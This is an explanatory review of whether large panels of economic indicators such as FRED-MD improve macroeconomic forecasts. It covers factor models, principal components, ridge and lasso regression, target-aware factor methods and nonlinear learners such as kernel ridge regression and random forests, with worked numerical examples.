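# Do many economic predictors improve machine-learning forecasts? Factor models and data-rich forecasting

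## The question, the data and how forecasts are scored

Macroeconomic forecasters predict economy-wide quantities such as output, employment, inflation and interest rates, usually months or quarters ahead. Central banks use these forecasts to set interest rates, and finance ministries use them to draw up budgets. The simplest methods need very little data. An autoregression, for instance, predicts a variable using only its own recent values. Such simple methods have been hard to beat, particularly for inflation.

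Statistical agencies publish far more than that, and since the late 1990s economists have built methods that take in a hundred or more indicators at once. The first question is whether those indicators make forecasts more accurate than a few would. The second is whether the answer changes when the forecaster uses a nonlinear learner, a machine-learning method that estimates the shape of a relationship from data instead of assuming a straight line. Researchers disagree, especially on the second question. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, called nonlinearity "the true game changer". Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, found that it added little once they had controlled the complexity of their models. Their tests differed, though, since the first team forecast five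 US variables up to two years ahead and the second forecast the unemployment rate one month ahead.

### FRED-MD, the standard panel

Most of the US evidence comes from FRED-MD, a free monthly panel (a set of many series observed over the same months) that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. Before it existed, researchers assembled their own panels, mostly from commercial databases whose licences prohibited sharing the data. *FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) introduced the dataset, which had 134 series starting in January 1959 and was modelled on the panels that the economists James Stock and Mark Watson had built since 1996.

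The panel has shrunk a little since. The St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD* lists one addition, a measure of stock-market volatility, and nine removals. Seven of those were business-survey series that the Institute for Supply Management asked the bank to take down in 2016. So Goulet Coulombe and colleagues worked with 134 series, while McCracken and Ng's 2021 paper *FRED-QD* reported that the panel had 128. The August 2026 edition has 126, of which 101 run without gaps from 1990 to June 2026, according to Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) in *Foundation or Formula?*. The bank also archives vintages, copies of the dataset as it stood in a given month, back to August 1999.

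The series fall into eight groups. The counts here are from macroforecast's *FRED-MD*, the documentation of a forecasting software package, as of June 2026.

| Group | Series | Examples | Usual transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 16 | industrial production, real personal income | growth rate |
| Labor market | 31 | payroll employment, unemployment rate | growth rate; change for rates |
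| Housing | 10 | housing starts and permits, national and regional | logarithm |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 10 | retail sales, consumer sentiment | growth rate |
| Money and credit | 13 | money stock, business loans | change in growth rate |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 | Treasury yields, dollar–yen rate | change for yields; none for spreads |
| Prices | 20 | consumer and producer prices, oil | change in growth rate |
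| Stock market | 4 | S&P 500, volatility index | varies |

The predictors overlap a lot. The housing group contains two national totals and their regional parts, and the price group contains several versions of the consumer price index that differ by one category of spending.

The last column is needed because most forecasting methods assume stationary inputs, meaning series whose average and variability stay the same over time. Industrial production has grown for decades, and a regression of one trending series on another mostly picks up the two trends. FRED-MD therefore includes a code that specifies how to transform each series. For industrial production, the transformation is the difference in logarithms, so a rise in the index from 100 to 101 becomes growth of about 1%. For prices, it is a second difference, so a rise in monthly inflation from 0.2% to 0.3% becomes a change of 0.1 points.

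Papers that forecast inflation don't all follow the code for prices. McCracken and Ng follow it and forecast the change in inflation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues forecast inflation itself, after trying both and finding that this gave smaller errors. Two papers that both report results for "CPI" may therefore have forecast different variables.

### The forecasting equation and its two input sets

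Nearly every method in this literature fits one equation:

$$y_{t+h} = g(Z_t) + e_{t+h}$$

Here $y$ is the target, $t$ is the month when the forecast is made, and $h$ is the horizon in months. $Z_t$ contains the inputs known at $t$, $g$ is the function that turns them into a forecast, and $e$ is the part of the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. For a target that trends, such as industrial production, $y_{t+h}$ is the average growth rate over the next $h$ months, $(1/h)\ln(Y_{t+h}/Y_t)$.

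The size of $Z_t$ separates the two camps. In the notation of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, with $X$ for the panel,

$$H_t^- = \{y_t, y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-p}\}, \qquad H_t^+ = H_t^- \cup \{X_t, X_{t-1}, \dots, X_{t-q}\}.$$

The first set is data-poor and contains only past values of the target, though other studies use the term more loosely and allow a few chosen series. The second is data-rich and grows quickly because each series usually enters with several lags. *Yield Curve Prediction with Machine Learning* (2026) uses three lags of each of 123 FRED-MD series, for a total of 369 predictors. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), which studies the inflation surge of 2021, uses more than 500 inputs: four lags of about 128 series, plus eight principal components. These components are weighted averages of the series, with weights chosen to capture as much of the panel's variance as possible.

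Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also split the forecast error into three parts, which explains why it is not obvious whether many predictors improve forecasts. The approximation error arises when the chosen method cannot represent the true relationship, as a straight line cannot follow a curve. The estimation error arises because the version fitted to the data differs from the best one the method could represent. The third part, $e_{t+h}$, cannot be predicted from the inputs.

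A large panel can reduce the unpredictable part, since it may contain information that the target's own past lacks, and a nonlinear learner can reduce the approximation error. Both tend to increase the estimation error, because they leave more to estimate from the same few hundred months.

### The learners

Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on past data. Ridge regression adds a penalty, $\lambda\sum\beta_k^2$, to that sum. The penalty shrinks every coefficient towards zero without setting any to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ shrinks them more. Lasso instead uses the penalty $\lambda\sum|\beta_k|$, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so lasso also selects predictors.

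A random forest averages the forecasts of many regression trees, because single trees are unstable. A tree splits past months into groups by simple thresholds, such as whether unemployment is rising and then whether credit spreads are above some level, and forecasts the average outcome of the group that the current month falls into. Each tree is built from a random sample of months, with only a random subset of predictors available at each split. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues grow 500 trees.

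Kernel ridge regression measures how similar the current month's inputs are to those of each past month, and its forecast is a weighted sum of these similarities. With the usual Gaussian kernel, the similarity between months with inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. This gives the same forecast as a ridge regression on a very large set of nonlinear transformations of the inputs, without computing any of them explicitly.

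A neural network passes the inputs through layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of what it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and the last layer produces the forecast. With no hidden layers, the network is a linear regression. With 130 inputs, a first hidden layer of only ten units needs 1,310 parameters.

All of these methods except least squares have settings that the forecaster must choose, such as $\lambda$ or the number of layers. Forecasters usually choose them by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the past data with each candidate setting, measuring its error on the part left out, and keeping the setting with the smallest error.

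### Why many predictors are a problem

For least squares the cost of extra predictors has an exact formula. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, consider independent Gaussian predictors. If the model uses $k$ of them and has $T$ observations, the expected squared forecast error is

$$(\sigma^2 + \omega)\left(1 + \frac{k}{T-k-1}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\omega$ is the signal in the predictors that the model leaves out. The formula holds as long as $k$ is at most $T-2$; when $k$ is within one of $T$, the expected error is infinite. If nothing useful is left out, $\omega$ is zero and the second factor alone gives the price of estimation.

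| Predictors ($k$) | Months ($T$) | Squared error, as a multiple of the noise | Root error, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 130 | 240 | 2.19 | 1.48 |
| 130 | 700 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 369 | 700 | 2.12 | 1.46 |

These sample sizes are realistic. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use data starting in 1960 and begin forecasting in 1980, so they train their first models on about 240 months of data and their last on almost 700.

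The formula also shows how much extra predictors must explain to be worth adding. Suppose a forecaster already uses five predictors and could add 125 more. With 240 months of data, adding them improves least-squares forecasts only if they explain more than 53% of the variance that the first five leave unexplained. With 700 months the threshold falls to 18%, which is still high for macroeconomic data.

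Plain least squares does not benefit from the overlap among FRED-MD's series, even though they carry much less than 126 separate pieces of information. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026), a paper on decision models, gives the same $k/(T-k-1)$ penalty for Gaussian predictors with any pattern of correlation. To benefit from the overlap, a forecaster needs to compress the panel into a few factors or shrink the coefficients.

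The Gaussian assumption probably also makes least squares look better than it is. Tipton (2026) shows in *Designing for Prediction* that the penalty grows when a few observations are far from the rest. In her designs with 100 observations and ten predictors, skewed predictors raised the penalty by about a third on average. Her setting is cross-sectional, but economic data also have outlying observations, such as the months of the 2008 financial crisis.

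### Scoring a forecast

A model with many parameters can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so researchers judge models on data that were not used to estimate them. The standard design is the pseudo-out-of-sample test. The researcher goes back to a past month, estimates the model using only earlier data, makes a forecast and records the error, then repeats this for each following month. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues do this for every month from January 1980 to December 2017, which gives 456 forecasts for each target and horizon. The test is "pseudo" because the researcher usually works with today's revised figures, which were not available at the time.

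The root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) is the square root of the average squared forecast error. Dividing a model's RMSFE by that of a benchmark gives its relative RMSFE. If a benchmark autoregression misses by 2, −1 and 2 percentage points over three months, and a data-rich model misses by 1, −1 and 2, their mean squared errors are 3 and 2, their RMSFEs are 1.73 and 1.41, and the data-rich model's relative RMSFE is 0.82. A value below 1 means the data-rich model was more accurate than the benchmark by this measure.

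Some papers report ratios of mean squared errors without taking the square root. McCracken and Ng report that adding one factor to an autoregression gave a ratio of 0.63 for forecasts of employment twelve months ahead over 1970–2014, which is equivalent to a relative RMSFE of 0.79.

The out-of-sample R-squared is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's mean squared error to the baseline's, so the three-month example gives 0.33. It has no lower bound, as *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) notes, and a negative value means that the baseline forecast better. Studies use different baselines. *Forecasting realized volatility in the stock market* (2025) uses a rival model, while Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measure against the target's variation around its own mean. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026) uses the mean of the test year itself, which no forecaster could have known in advance.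 R-squared values from different studies can therefore be compared only after checking each study's baseline.

The Diebold–Mariano test assesses whether a gain is more than luck. It takes the difference between the two models' squared errors in each month, averages the differences, and divides by the standard error of that average, allowing for correlated errors in forecasts over overlapping horizons. A result beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In the three-month example, the differences are 3, 0 and 0, so the whole gain came from one month. Their average is 1 and its standard error is also 1, so the statistic is only 1. Ebrahim and colleagues dropped the test from part of their study because, with three forecast dates per series, it has no power, even after a small-sample correction.

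The standard critical values don't apply when the large model contains the small one, as a data-rich regression usually contains the autoregression. McCracken and Ng use a statistic designed for this case, which can detect information in the extra predictors even when accuracy barely changes. In forecasts of employment one month ahead, adding a second factor was statistically significant over 1970–2014, although the ratio of squared errors was 1.00 to two decimals.

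The number of tests also matters. When McCracken and Ng compared factors from FRED-MD with factors from the older commercial panels, 9 of 96 comparisons were significant. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about five.

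## How a few factors can stand in for a large panel

In a recession, industrial production, employment and new orders tend to fall in the same months, and interest rates usually fall too. A factor model attributes this shared movement to a few unobserved variables, called factors, and treats the rest of each series as noise specific to that series. If a forecaster can recover the factors, three of them plus four past values of the target can replace the whole panel. With 240 months of data, the least-squares formula given earlier implies that this reduces estimation error from 119% of the noise variance with 130 predictors to 3% with these seven.

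### The model and the forecast

The model for the panel is

$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + u_t.$$

Here $X_t$ lists the values of the $N$ series in month $t$, and $F_t$ contains the $r$ factors, with $r$ much smaller than $N$. The matrix $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor. The last term is the movement specific to each series, such as the effect of a strike on car production or of a mild winter on Midwestern housing starts. Economists call it idiosyncratic noise, though some of it may be useful information about that series.

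The forecast comes from a second equation, which regresses the future target on the factors and the target's own past:

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta' F_t + \gamma_0 y_t + \dots + \gamma_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_{t+h}.$$

This is the diffusion-index forecast. *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (Stock and Watson, 2002) applied it to eight monthly US series with 215 predictors. The forecaster observes neither $F_t$ nor $\Lambda$, so forecasting takes four steps.

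1. Transform each series so that it is stationary, then standardise it to mean zero and variance one. Otherwise the series that swing most, such as oil prices, would dominate the factors.
2. Compute the principal components. These are the values of $F$ and $\Lambda$ that minimise the sum of squared differences between $X$ and $\Lambda F$ over all series and months. The components come in order of how much of the panel's variance they explain.
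3. Choose how many components to keep.
4. Regress the target on the kept components and its own lags by least squares, then insert the latest values to get the forecast.

A pseudo-out-of-sample test repeats all four steps at every forecast date. For a twelve-month-ahead forecast made in January 1970, the components can use data through that month. The regression can use predictors only through January 1969, because the outcomes twelve months after any later predictors are not yet known.

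The factors are defined only up to a rotation, which here means any invertible linear transformation. For example, doubling a factor and halving its loadings leaves the panel unchanged. The forecast doesn't change either, because the regression coefficients adjust, but a name such as "the real activity factor" is an interpretation that the economist adds afterwards.

Step 3 needs a rule, because an extra component always improves the fit to the panel. Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, proposed several, of which a typical one is to pick the $k$ that minimises

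$$\ln V(k) + k\,\frac{N+T}{NT}\,\ln \min(N,T),$$

where $V(k)$ is the average squared residual of the panel after removing $k$ components. Each extra factor brings about $N$ new loadings and $T$ new monthly values, all estimated from $NT$ data points, and the fraction in the penalty reflects this. With 126 series and 700 months the penalty is 0.045 per factor, so another factor has to remove about 4.4% of the variance still unexplained. The usual Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which looks only at the number of months, would ask for 0.9%.

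That difference matters a lot. In simulated panels of 100 series and 100 months with a single true factor, the rule above picked one factor, the BIC picked 3.2 on average, and the more lenient Akaike criterion picked eight, the most the simulation allowed. Bai and Ng's rules were accurate once both dimensions of the panel reached about 40, but useless with ten series. *Determining the number of factors from empirical distribution of eigenvalues* (Onatski, 2010) offers an alternative estimator for panels whose idiosyncratic terms are substantially correlated.

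### What averaging recovers

Suppose there is one factor with variance 1, every series has a loading of 1, and every series has independent noise with variance 1. Half of each series is then signal. Since the series are all alike, the first principal component is proportional to their plain average, which equals the factor plus the average noise. The average noise has variance $1/N$, so the squared correlation between the average and the factor is

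$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/N} = \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

Now suppose every pair of noises has the same correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average noise becomes $\rho + (1-\rho)/N$. Only the second part vanishes as $N$ grows, so the share recovered can never exceed $1/(1+\rho)$.

| Series averaged | Factor variance recovered, independent noise | Same, noise correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
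| 10 | 90.9% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 97.6% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 82.8% |
| no limit | 100% | 83.3% |

Adding more series improves the forecast even less than it improves the estimate of the factor. If the true factor explains 40% of the target's variance, the average of ten series with independent noise explains 36.4% and the average of a hundred explains 39.6%, a gain of about three percentage points. With correlated noise the figures are 31.3% and 33.1%, a gain of about two points.

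Adding more series does not always improve the estimated factor. In *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?*, Boivin and Ng (2003) point out that including every series twice leaves the error in the estimated factor unchanged. They also show how adding series can make an average worse. Ten series with noise variance 1 give an average with noise variance 0.1, and adding ten series with noise variance 4 raises it to 0.125. Principal components are less vulnerable to this than a plain average, because they put small weights on standardised series that share little with the rest. In this case the noise variance would fall to about 0.084. Correlated noise is harder to deal with, because a group of series that move together for their own reasons is hard to distinguish from a group that shares a factor.

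### What the theorems establish

The averaging argument carries over to the general model. *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2002) proved that the principal components converge to the true factors as the numbers of series and months both grow, and that the resulting forecast converges to the one a forecaster who knew the true factors and coefficients would make. Both results hold even when there are more series than months, a case that least squares on the panel can't handle.

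The panel needs many series and many months because the forecaster has to estimate both the factors and the loadings. Even if the loadings were known, estimating the factor in each month would require averaging across many series, and estimating the loadings from known factors would still require regressions over many months.

The proofs need three main assumptions:

- Every factor is pervasive, which means that it accounts for a share of the panel's average variance that does not fade as more series come in.
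- The idiosyncratic terms are at most weakly correlated. A typical series may share noise with a few others, but the sum of its correlations with all the others has to stay bounded as the panel grows. The 0.2 example breaks this condition. Noise that every series shares is really a second factor, and with identical loadings no method can separate it from the first.
- The forecasting regression is well behaved and the loadings are roughly stable. Small drifts do no damage in the limit, provided that a large part of the panel does not shift at once.

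These results describe a limit and don't give the sample size needed to get close to it. In simulations, Stock and Watson computed a score that equals 1 when forecasts from the estimated factors match those from the true ones. With five factors and 100 months, the score was 0.93 for 100 series and 0.98 for 500. With 25 months and 50 series, it was 0.65. Making a quarter of the series unrelated to any factor barely lowered the score. Combining persistent factors, correlated noise, drifting loadings and irrelevant series lowered it much more, to 0.71 with five factors and 0.57 with ten. Macroeconomic panels plausibly have all of these problems to some degree.

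A forecaster also wants to know whether to trust the standard errors, given that the regressors are themselves estimates. Bai and Ng (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, showed that the coefficients behave as if the factors were observed when $\sqrt{T}/N$ goes to zero. With 126 series this ratio is 0.12 for 240 months and 0.21 for 700, so the condition looks tolerable for US monthly data. Forecast intervals are another matter. The variance of the forecast error has the form

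$$\sigma^2_\varepsilon + \frac{a}{T} + \frac{b}{N},$$

where the three terms come from the unpredictable part of the outcome, the estimated coefficients and the estimated current value of the factors. Dropping the last term is safe only if $T/N$ is small, and for 700 months and 126 series it is 5.6. An interval that omits it will be too narrow, although probably not by much when the first term is large.

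The $b/N$ term is also why a longer history cannot replace a broader panel. In the example above, ten series leave 9% of the factor's variance unrecovered even after a century of data. The $\sqrt{T}/N$ condition applies only to regressions on factors alone. Fosten (2017), in *Confidence Intervals in Regressions with Estimated Factors and Idiosyncratic Components*, found that standard errors need a further adjustment when the regression also includes the estimated idiosyncratic part of a series, as a forecaster might do with oil prices in an inflation equation.

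### Why ridge regression gives nearly the same forecast

Ridge regression looks like the opposite strategy, because it keeps every series and gives each one a coefficient. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, showed why the two end up close together. Least squares, principal component regression and ridge can all be written as a weighted sum over the principal components of the panel:

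$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i\, \hat a_i \hat f_i,$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the current value of component $i$ and $\hat a_i$ is its least-squares coefficient. The methods differ only in the weights. Least squares sets every $w_i$ to 1. Principal component regression sets the first $r$ to 1 and the others to 0. Ridge uses

$$w_i = \frac{d_i}{d_i + \lambda/T},$$

where $d_i$ is the variance of the component and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. Components with large variance keep nearly all their weight and components with small variance lose nearly all of it.

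With 100 standardised series from the one-factor example and independent noise, the first component has variance 50.5 and the other 99 have variance 0.5 each. If $\lambda/T$ is 5, ridge gives the first component a weight of 0.91 and each of the others 0.09, close to the weights of 1 and 0 in principal component regression.

The penalty has to grow with the panel, however. With 1,000 series, the first component has variance 500.5 and the other 999 still have variance 0.5. The same penalty gives each minor component a weight of 0.09, as before, but there are now ten times as many of them, so their combined estimation error rises from about one ordinary regression coefficient's worth to about eight. Raising $\lambda/T$ to 50 cuts their weights to 0.01 and makes the error negligible, while the first component keeps a weight of 0.91.

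De Mol and colleagues proved this in general. The ridge forecast is consistent if the target depends on the factors, most series carry information about them, and the penalty grows with the number of series. If the idiosyncratic terms are also weakly correlated, it converges to the forecast based on the true factors, as the diffusion-index forecast does. Chi and colleagues describe the two methods as asymptotically equivalent when predictors are strongly correlated, as they are in macroeconomic panels. In De Mol and colleagues' data, with 131 series, ridge regression forecast well when the penalty was between half and ten times the number of series. Its forecasts correlated most closely with the principal component forecasts when they were most accurate.

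Ridge and principal component regression can still differ in a finite sample, because real panels have no clean gap between large and small components. With $\lambda/T$ at 5, ridge gives half weight to a component with variance 5, whereas principal component regression must either keep it or drop it. Ridge is therefore less sensitive to a wrong choice of $r$.

Lasso selects individual series according to the target, so it doesn't fit the formula. De Mol and colleagues found that its forecasts were about as accurate as the others and highly correlated with them. The selected series changed over time, though usually within the same economic category. When many series carry almost the same information, a small change in the data can make lasso swap one for another, so its selection is weak evidence of which indicator matters.

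### When the leading components are the wrong ones

Principal components analysis ranks patterns by how much of the panel's variation they explain. This ranking can go wrong in several ways, some of which reinforce each other.

A factor can be weak, meaning that it affects few series or affects them only slightly. For example, a real factor that explains 10% of the variance of 20 standardised series produces a component with variance 2.9. Five near-identical series whose noises correlate at 0.98, such as several versions of one stock index, produce a component with variance 4.9 even with no economy-wide factor behind them. The redundant group's component comes first because its variance is larger. A forecaster who keeps too few components will therefore lose the real factor, and keeping more means also estimating coefficients on components like the redundant one.

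More cautious rules for the number of factors address only the second of these errors. Bai and Ng (2017), in *Principal Components and Regularized Estimation of Factor Models*, add ridge penalties to the computation of the components, which shrinks them and can remove the smallest. This biases the factor estimates but can reduce their mean squared error. Their criterion picks fewer factors when weak factors or large measurement noise would otherwise inflate the count. If a weak factor is the one that predicts the target, a stricter criterion makes the forecast worse by dropping it.

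Even a strong factor may be irrelevant to the target. Suppose 80 of 100 standardized series load on factor A and the other 20 load on factor B, and each factor explains half the variance of its series. The component for A then has variance 40.5 and the component for B has variance 10.5. If the target depends only on B, a forecaster who keeps one component keeps A, which doesn't help predict the target. Ridge has a milder form of this weakness because it shrinks B more than A regardless of the target. De Mol and colleagues say that both methods do badly when the target is tied to a low-ranking component.

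A similar pattern appears in Stock and Watson's own forecasts of US industrial production twelve months ahead, which used 149 series and covered 1970–1997. With one component, the mean squared error was 0.94 times that of an autoregression. With two it was 0.62, with three 0.55 and with four 0.56. The component that explained the most variance helped little by itself, and most of the gain came from adding the second and third.

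### Boivin and Ng's experiments

Boivin and Ng measured how much the composition of the panel matters. In one set of simulations, they mixed clean series with noisy ones and with series whose noise was correlated with that of the clean ones, in 12,150 configurations with 1,000 runs each. Adding clean series always helped. Noisy series helped at first and then stopped helping. Their fitted curve peaks at about 11 noisy series and returns to its starting point at about 22, but the second number is an extrapolation because no configuration had more than 15. Series with correlated noise made both the factors and the forecasts less accurate.

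A second simulation had two factors and two equally predictable targets, A and B, each driven by a different factor. Boivin and Ng measured the error relative to the size of the predictable part of the target, so an error of 1 is about as bad as ignoring the predictors. With 20 series for each factor, the errors for A and B were 0.22 and 1.07 using one component, and 0.19 and 0.30 using two. Adding 40 series that loaded weakly on A's factor and more heavily on B's shifted the single component towards B's factor. This raised the error for A from 0.22 to 0.83, even though target A had not changed. Adding 40 series of pure noise made almost no difference.

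Two components recovered 94.4% of the factors' variance from 40 informative series and only slightly more, 95.5%, from 100.

Boivin and Ng's test on actual data used 147 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998 to forecast eight targets twelve months ahead, starting in the early 1970s. The targets were four measures of real activity (industrial production, personal income, manufacturing and trade sales, and payroll employment) and four price indexes. After six factors were removed, the average absolute correlation between the noise in different series was only about 0.1, but 115 of the 147 series had a noise correlation above 0.5 with at least one other series. Boivin and Ng tried dropping the series with the most correlated noise, down-weighting every series according to its noise correlation, and extracting factors from one category at a time. The table gives average forecast errors relative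 to an autoregression with four lags.

| Series behind the factors | Number | Real targets | Price targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 147 | 0.759 | 0.808 |
| After dropping the most correlated | 71 | 0.860 | 0.810 |
| After dropping the second most correlated too | 33 | 0.723 | 0.811 |
| Same rule as the 33, updated at each date | 33 | 0.752 | 0.851 |
| All, weighted down for correlated noise | 147 | 0.719 | 0.811 |
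| Only prices, money, interest and exchange rates | 46 | 0.632 | 1.045 |
| Only output, jobs, trade and consumption | 60 | 1.003 | 0.843 |

Boivin and Ng concluded that factors from as few as 40 or so pre-screened series often do as well as factors from all 147, or better. The evidence that they do as well is solid, but the evidence that they do better is weaker. The set of 33 series was chosen using noise correlations from the full sample, which no forecaster had in 1975. When Boivin and Ng updated the selection with past data only, the error for real targets was 0.752, about the same as with all the series, and the error for prices was worse. The selection rule is also fragile. When they removed three factors instead of six before measuring the noise correlations, the 33 series selected gave an error of 0.937 for real targets. The intermediate set of 71 did worse than either the full panel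 or the set of 33.

Weighting the series gave steadier results than dropping some of them, with errors of 0.719 and 0.743 for real targets under the two settings. When Boivin and Ng forecast each of the 147 series in turn, the factors weighted this way beat the unweighted ones for about 65% of the series.

Factors from the 46 nominal series gave the largest gain, but only for real targets. For prices, they did worse than the autoregression. Boivin and Ng argue that factors from the target's own category add little because the equation already includes the target's lags. The useful information is in the other category, and in the full panel the many real series push it down the ranking. If they are right, the best panel depends on the target, and using a single set of factors for all targets is a compromise.

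### Factors that take the target into account

The usual factors are the same whatever variable the forecaster wants to predict. Wang, Zhu and Yu (2020), in *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, consider this one of the main drawbacks of the approach and prefer to select predictors directly. Including the current value and five lags of each of 128 series gives them 768 candidates. Several methods keep the factors but let the target variable influence them.

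The most direct method is to screen the panel first. Jushan Bai and Serena Ng published this idea in 2008, calling it targeted predictors. In the simplest version, the forecaster regresses the future target on its own lags and one series at a time, keeps the series with statistically significant coefficients, and extracts principal components from those. A variant uses lasso or a related algorithm to choose the series jointly, which avoids keeping many near-duplicate series. In the example where 80 series reflect factor A, 20 reflect factor B, and the target depends on B, a 5% test would keep all or nearly all of the 20 and about four of the 80, so B would dominate the first component.

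Scaled principal components replace the yes-or-no decision with a weight. The forecaster regresses the future target on each standardised series separately, multiplies the series by its estimated slope, and computes principal components of the rescaled panel. Suppose in the same example that B explains 40% of the target's variance. The slopes on the B series are about 0.45, whereas the slopes on the A series are pure estimation error, about 0.06 in size with 240 independent months. After rescaling, the component for B has a variance of about 2.1 and the component for A about 0.17, which reverses their original order.

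The three-pass regression filter, which Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt published in 2015, does something similar with three sets of ordinary regressions. The first regresses each series over time on the target, or on another variable that stands in for the relevant factor, and gives one slope per series. The second regresses each month's values of all the series on those slopes, and gives one number per month, the estimated factor. The third regresses the future target on this factor. Each regression has only a few coefficients, so the method still works when there are more series than months. Unlike principal components, it doesn't need to estimate factors that matter for the panel but not for the target.

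All three methods use the target to estimate something for each of a hundred or more series, which brings back part of the problem that factors were meant to solve. In a panel of 126 series with no predictive content, a 5% test will keep about six. The risk is greater at a twelve-month horizon, since successive outcomes share eleven of their twelve months and 240 months contain only 20 separate years. Ordinary standard errors ignore this overlap, so many more series pass by chance. The screening must also be repeated at each forecast date using only past data. In Boivin and Ng's test, a selection rule that did not use the target lost most of its advantage when they restricted it to past data, and a rule that does use the target can gain more from future data.

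## What nonlinear learners do with many inputs

A diffusion-index forecast is linear in the factors. If a one-point fall in the first factor lowers forecast employment growth by 0.2 points, it does so in both a boom and a credit crunch. Nonlinear learners remove that restriction. A forecaster can give them a large panel in three ways.

A nonlinear learner can use the raw panel of predictors. With 126 series, each entering with its current value and three lags, that gives 504 inputs. It can instead use estimated factors. Five factors and the target, with the same lags, make 24 inputs. It can also use both, as in the study of the 2021 inflation surge.

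The raw panel contains all the information, including news specific to one series, but the learner has only a few hundred months of data from which to identify the inputs that matter. Factors leave far fewer inputs to choose from but discard the series-specific news. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use factors in all their data-rich nonlinear models and advise practitioners to do the same. Their case for nonlinearity in a data-rich setting is therefore about nonlinear functions of a few factors, and we can't tell from it how well a random forest would forecast from the raw panel.

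### Kernel ridge regression on factors

In their version of kernel ridge regression, the inputs for month $t$ are

$$Z_t = \{y_t, \dots, y_{t-p},\; F_t, \dots, F_{t-q}\},$$

where $F$ contains the principal components of the panel. The forecast is

$$\hat y_{t+h} = k_t'\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}$ contains the past outcomes, $K$ contains the Gaussian similarity between every pair of past months, and $k_t$ contains the similarity between the current month and each past month. The forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, and months that resemble the present tend to get larger weights. Cross-validation has to choose five settings: the penalty $\lambda$, the kernel width $\sigma$, the two lag lengths and the number of factors.

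The method assumes that a few latent variables drive the target, but their effects can be nonlinear. For example, a fall in the activity factor could matter only when a financial factor is also low. An oil shock that moves few other series can affect the forecast only through the target's own lags. The factors are also estimates, so they contain errors. *Kernel Ridge Regression with Predicted Feature Inputs* (2025) analyses this case and shows how errors in the inputs effectively make the set of functions that the method searches more complex.

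Feeding all the series to the kernel would cause a different problem, because similarity depends on the distance between months across all inputs. Suppose there are 130 independent, standardised normal inputs, of which five matter. The squared distance between two months that match perfectly on those five is, on average, 10 less than between a random pair. The other 125 inputs' contribution to squared distance has a standard deviation of about 32, so chance differences in them largely hide the match. Real series move together, so distances between months mostly reflect the panel's leading components. As with ridge regression, this helps if those components drive the target and hurts if they don't.

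### How irrelevant inputs dilute a random forest

A forest does not use distances, but irrelevant inputs still get in its way, because each split can use only a random subset of the predictors. If $s$ of $N$ predictors are useful and a split considers $m$ of them, the chance that at least one useful predictor is available is

$$1 - \binom{N-s}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}.$$

Some common software packages set $m$ to about a third of the number of predictors, one popular package uses the square root of that number, and another uses all the predictors. The table shows the effect of these choices when five predictors are useful.

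| Predictors in total | Considered at each split | Chance that a useful one is available |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 43 (a third) | 87% |
| 130 | 11 (square root) | 36% |
| 20 | 7 (a third) | 92% |
| 20 | 4 (square root) | 72% |

The problem is smaller when macroeconomic series overlap. If each of the five useful series has three others that closely track it, 20 of the 130 series carry the useful signal, and the 36% rises to 85%.

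The chance that a useful predictor is available at a split is only an upper limit on the chance that the tree splits on it, since an irrelevant predictor can look better by luck. *Targeting predictors in random forest regression* (Borup, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) also derives a lower limit. Let $C^*$ be the true reduction in squared error from the best available split on a useful predictor, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the estimated reduction over all predictors and thresholds. An irrelevant predictor has a true reduction of zero, so its estimate is at most $\delta$, while the useful predictor's estimate is at least $C^*-\delta$. The tree must therefore choose the useful predictor over the irrelevant ones whenever $C^* > 2\delta$. Adding irrelevant predictors raises $\delta$ because it creates more chances of a large error, and adding data lowers it.

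In their simulations, one predictor was useful, the others were noise, and the tree could always choose the useful one. With 100 observations, a signal that accounts for a tenth of the target's variance and about one useful predictor in twenty, they put the chance of splitting on a useful one at around one half. Curved relationships, which are the main reason to use a forest, made the useful predictor harder to find. A single split captures 75% of the signal when the relationship is a straight line and about 31% when it is U-shaped. When the relationship was a wave with eight full cycles, the tree chose the useful predictor out of eight less than 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

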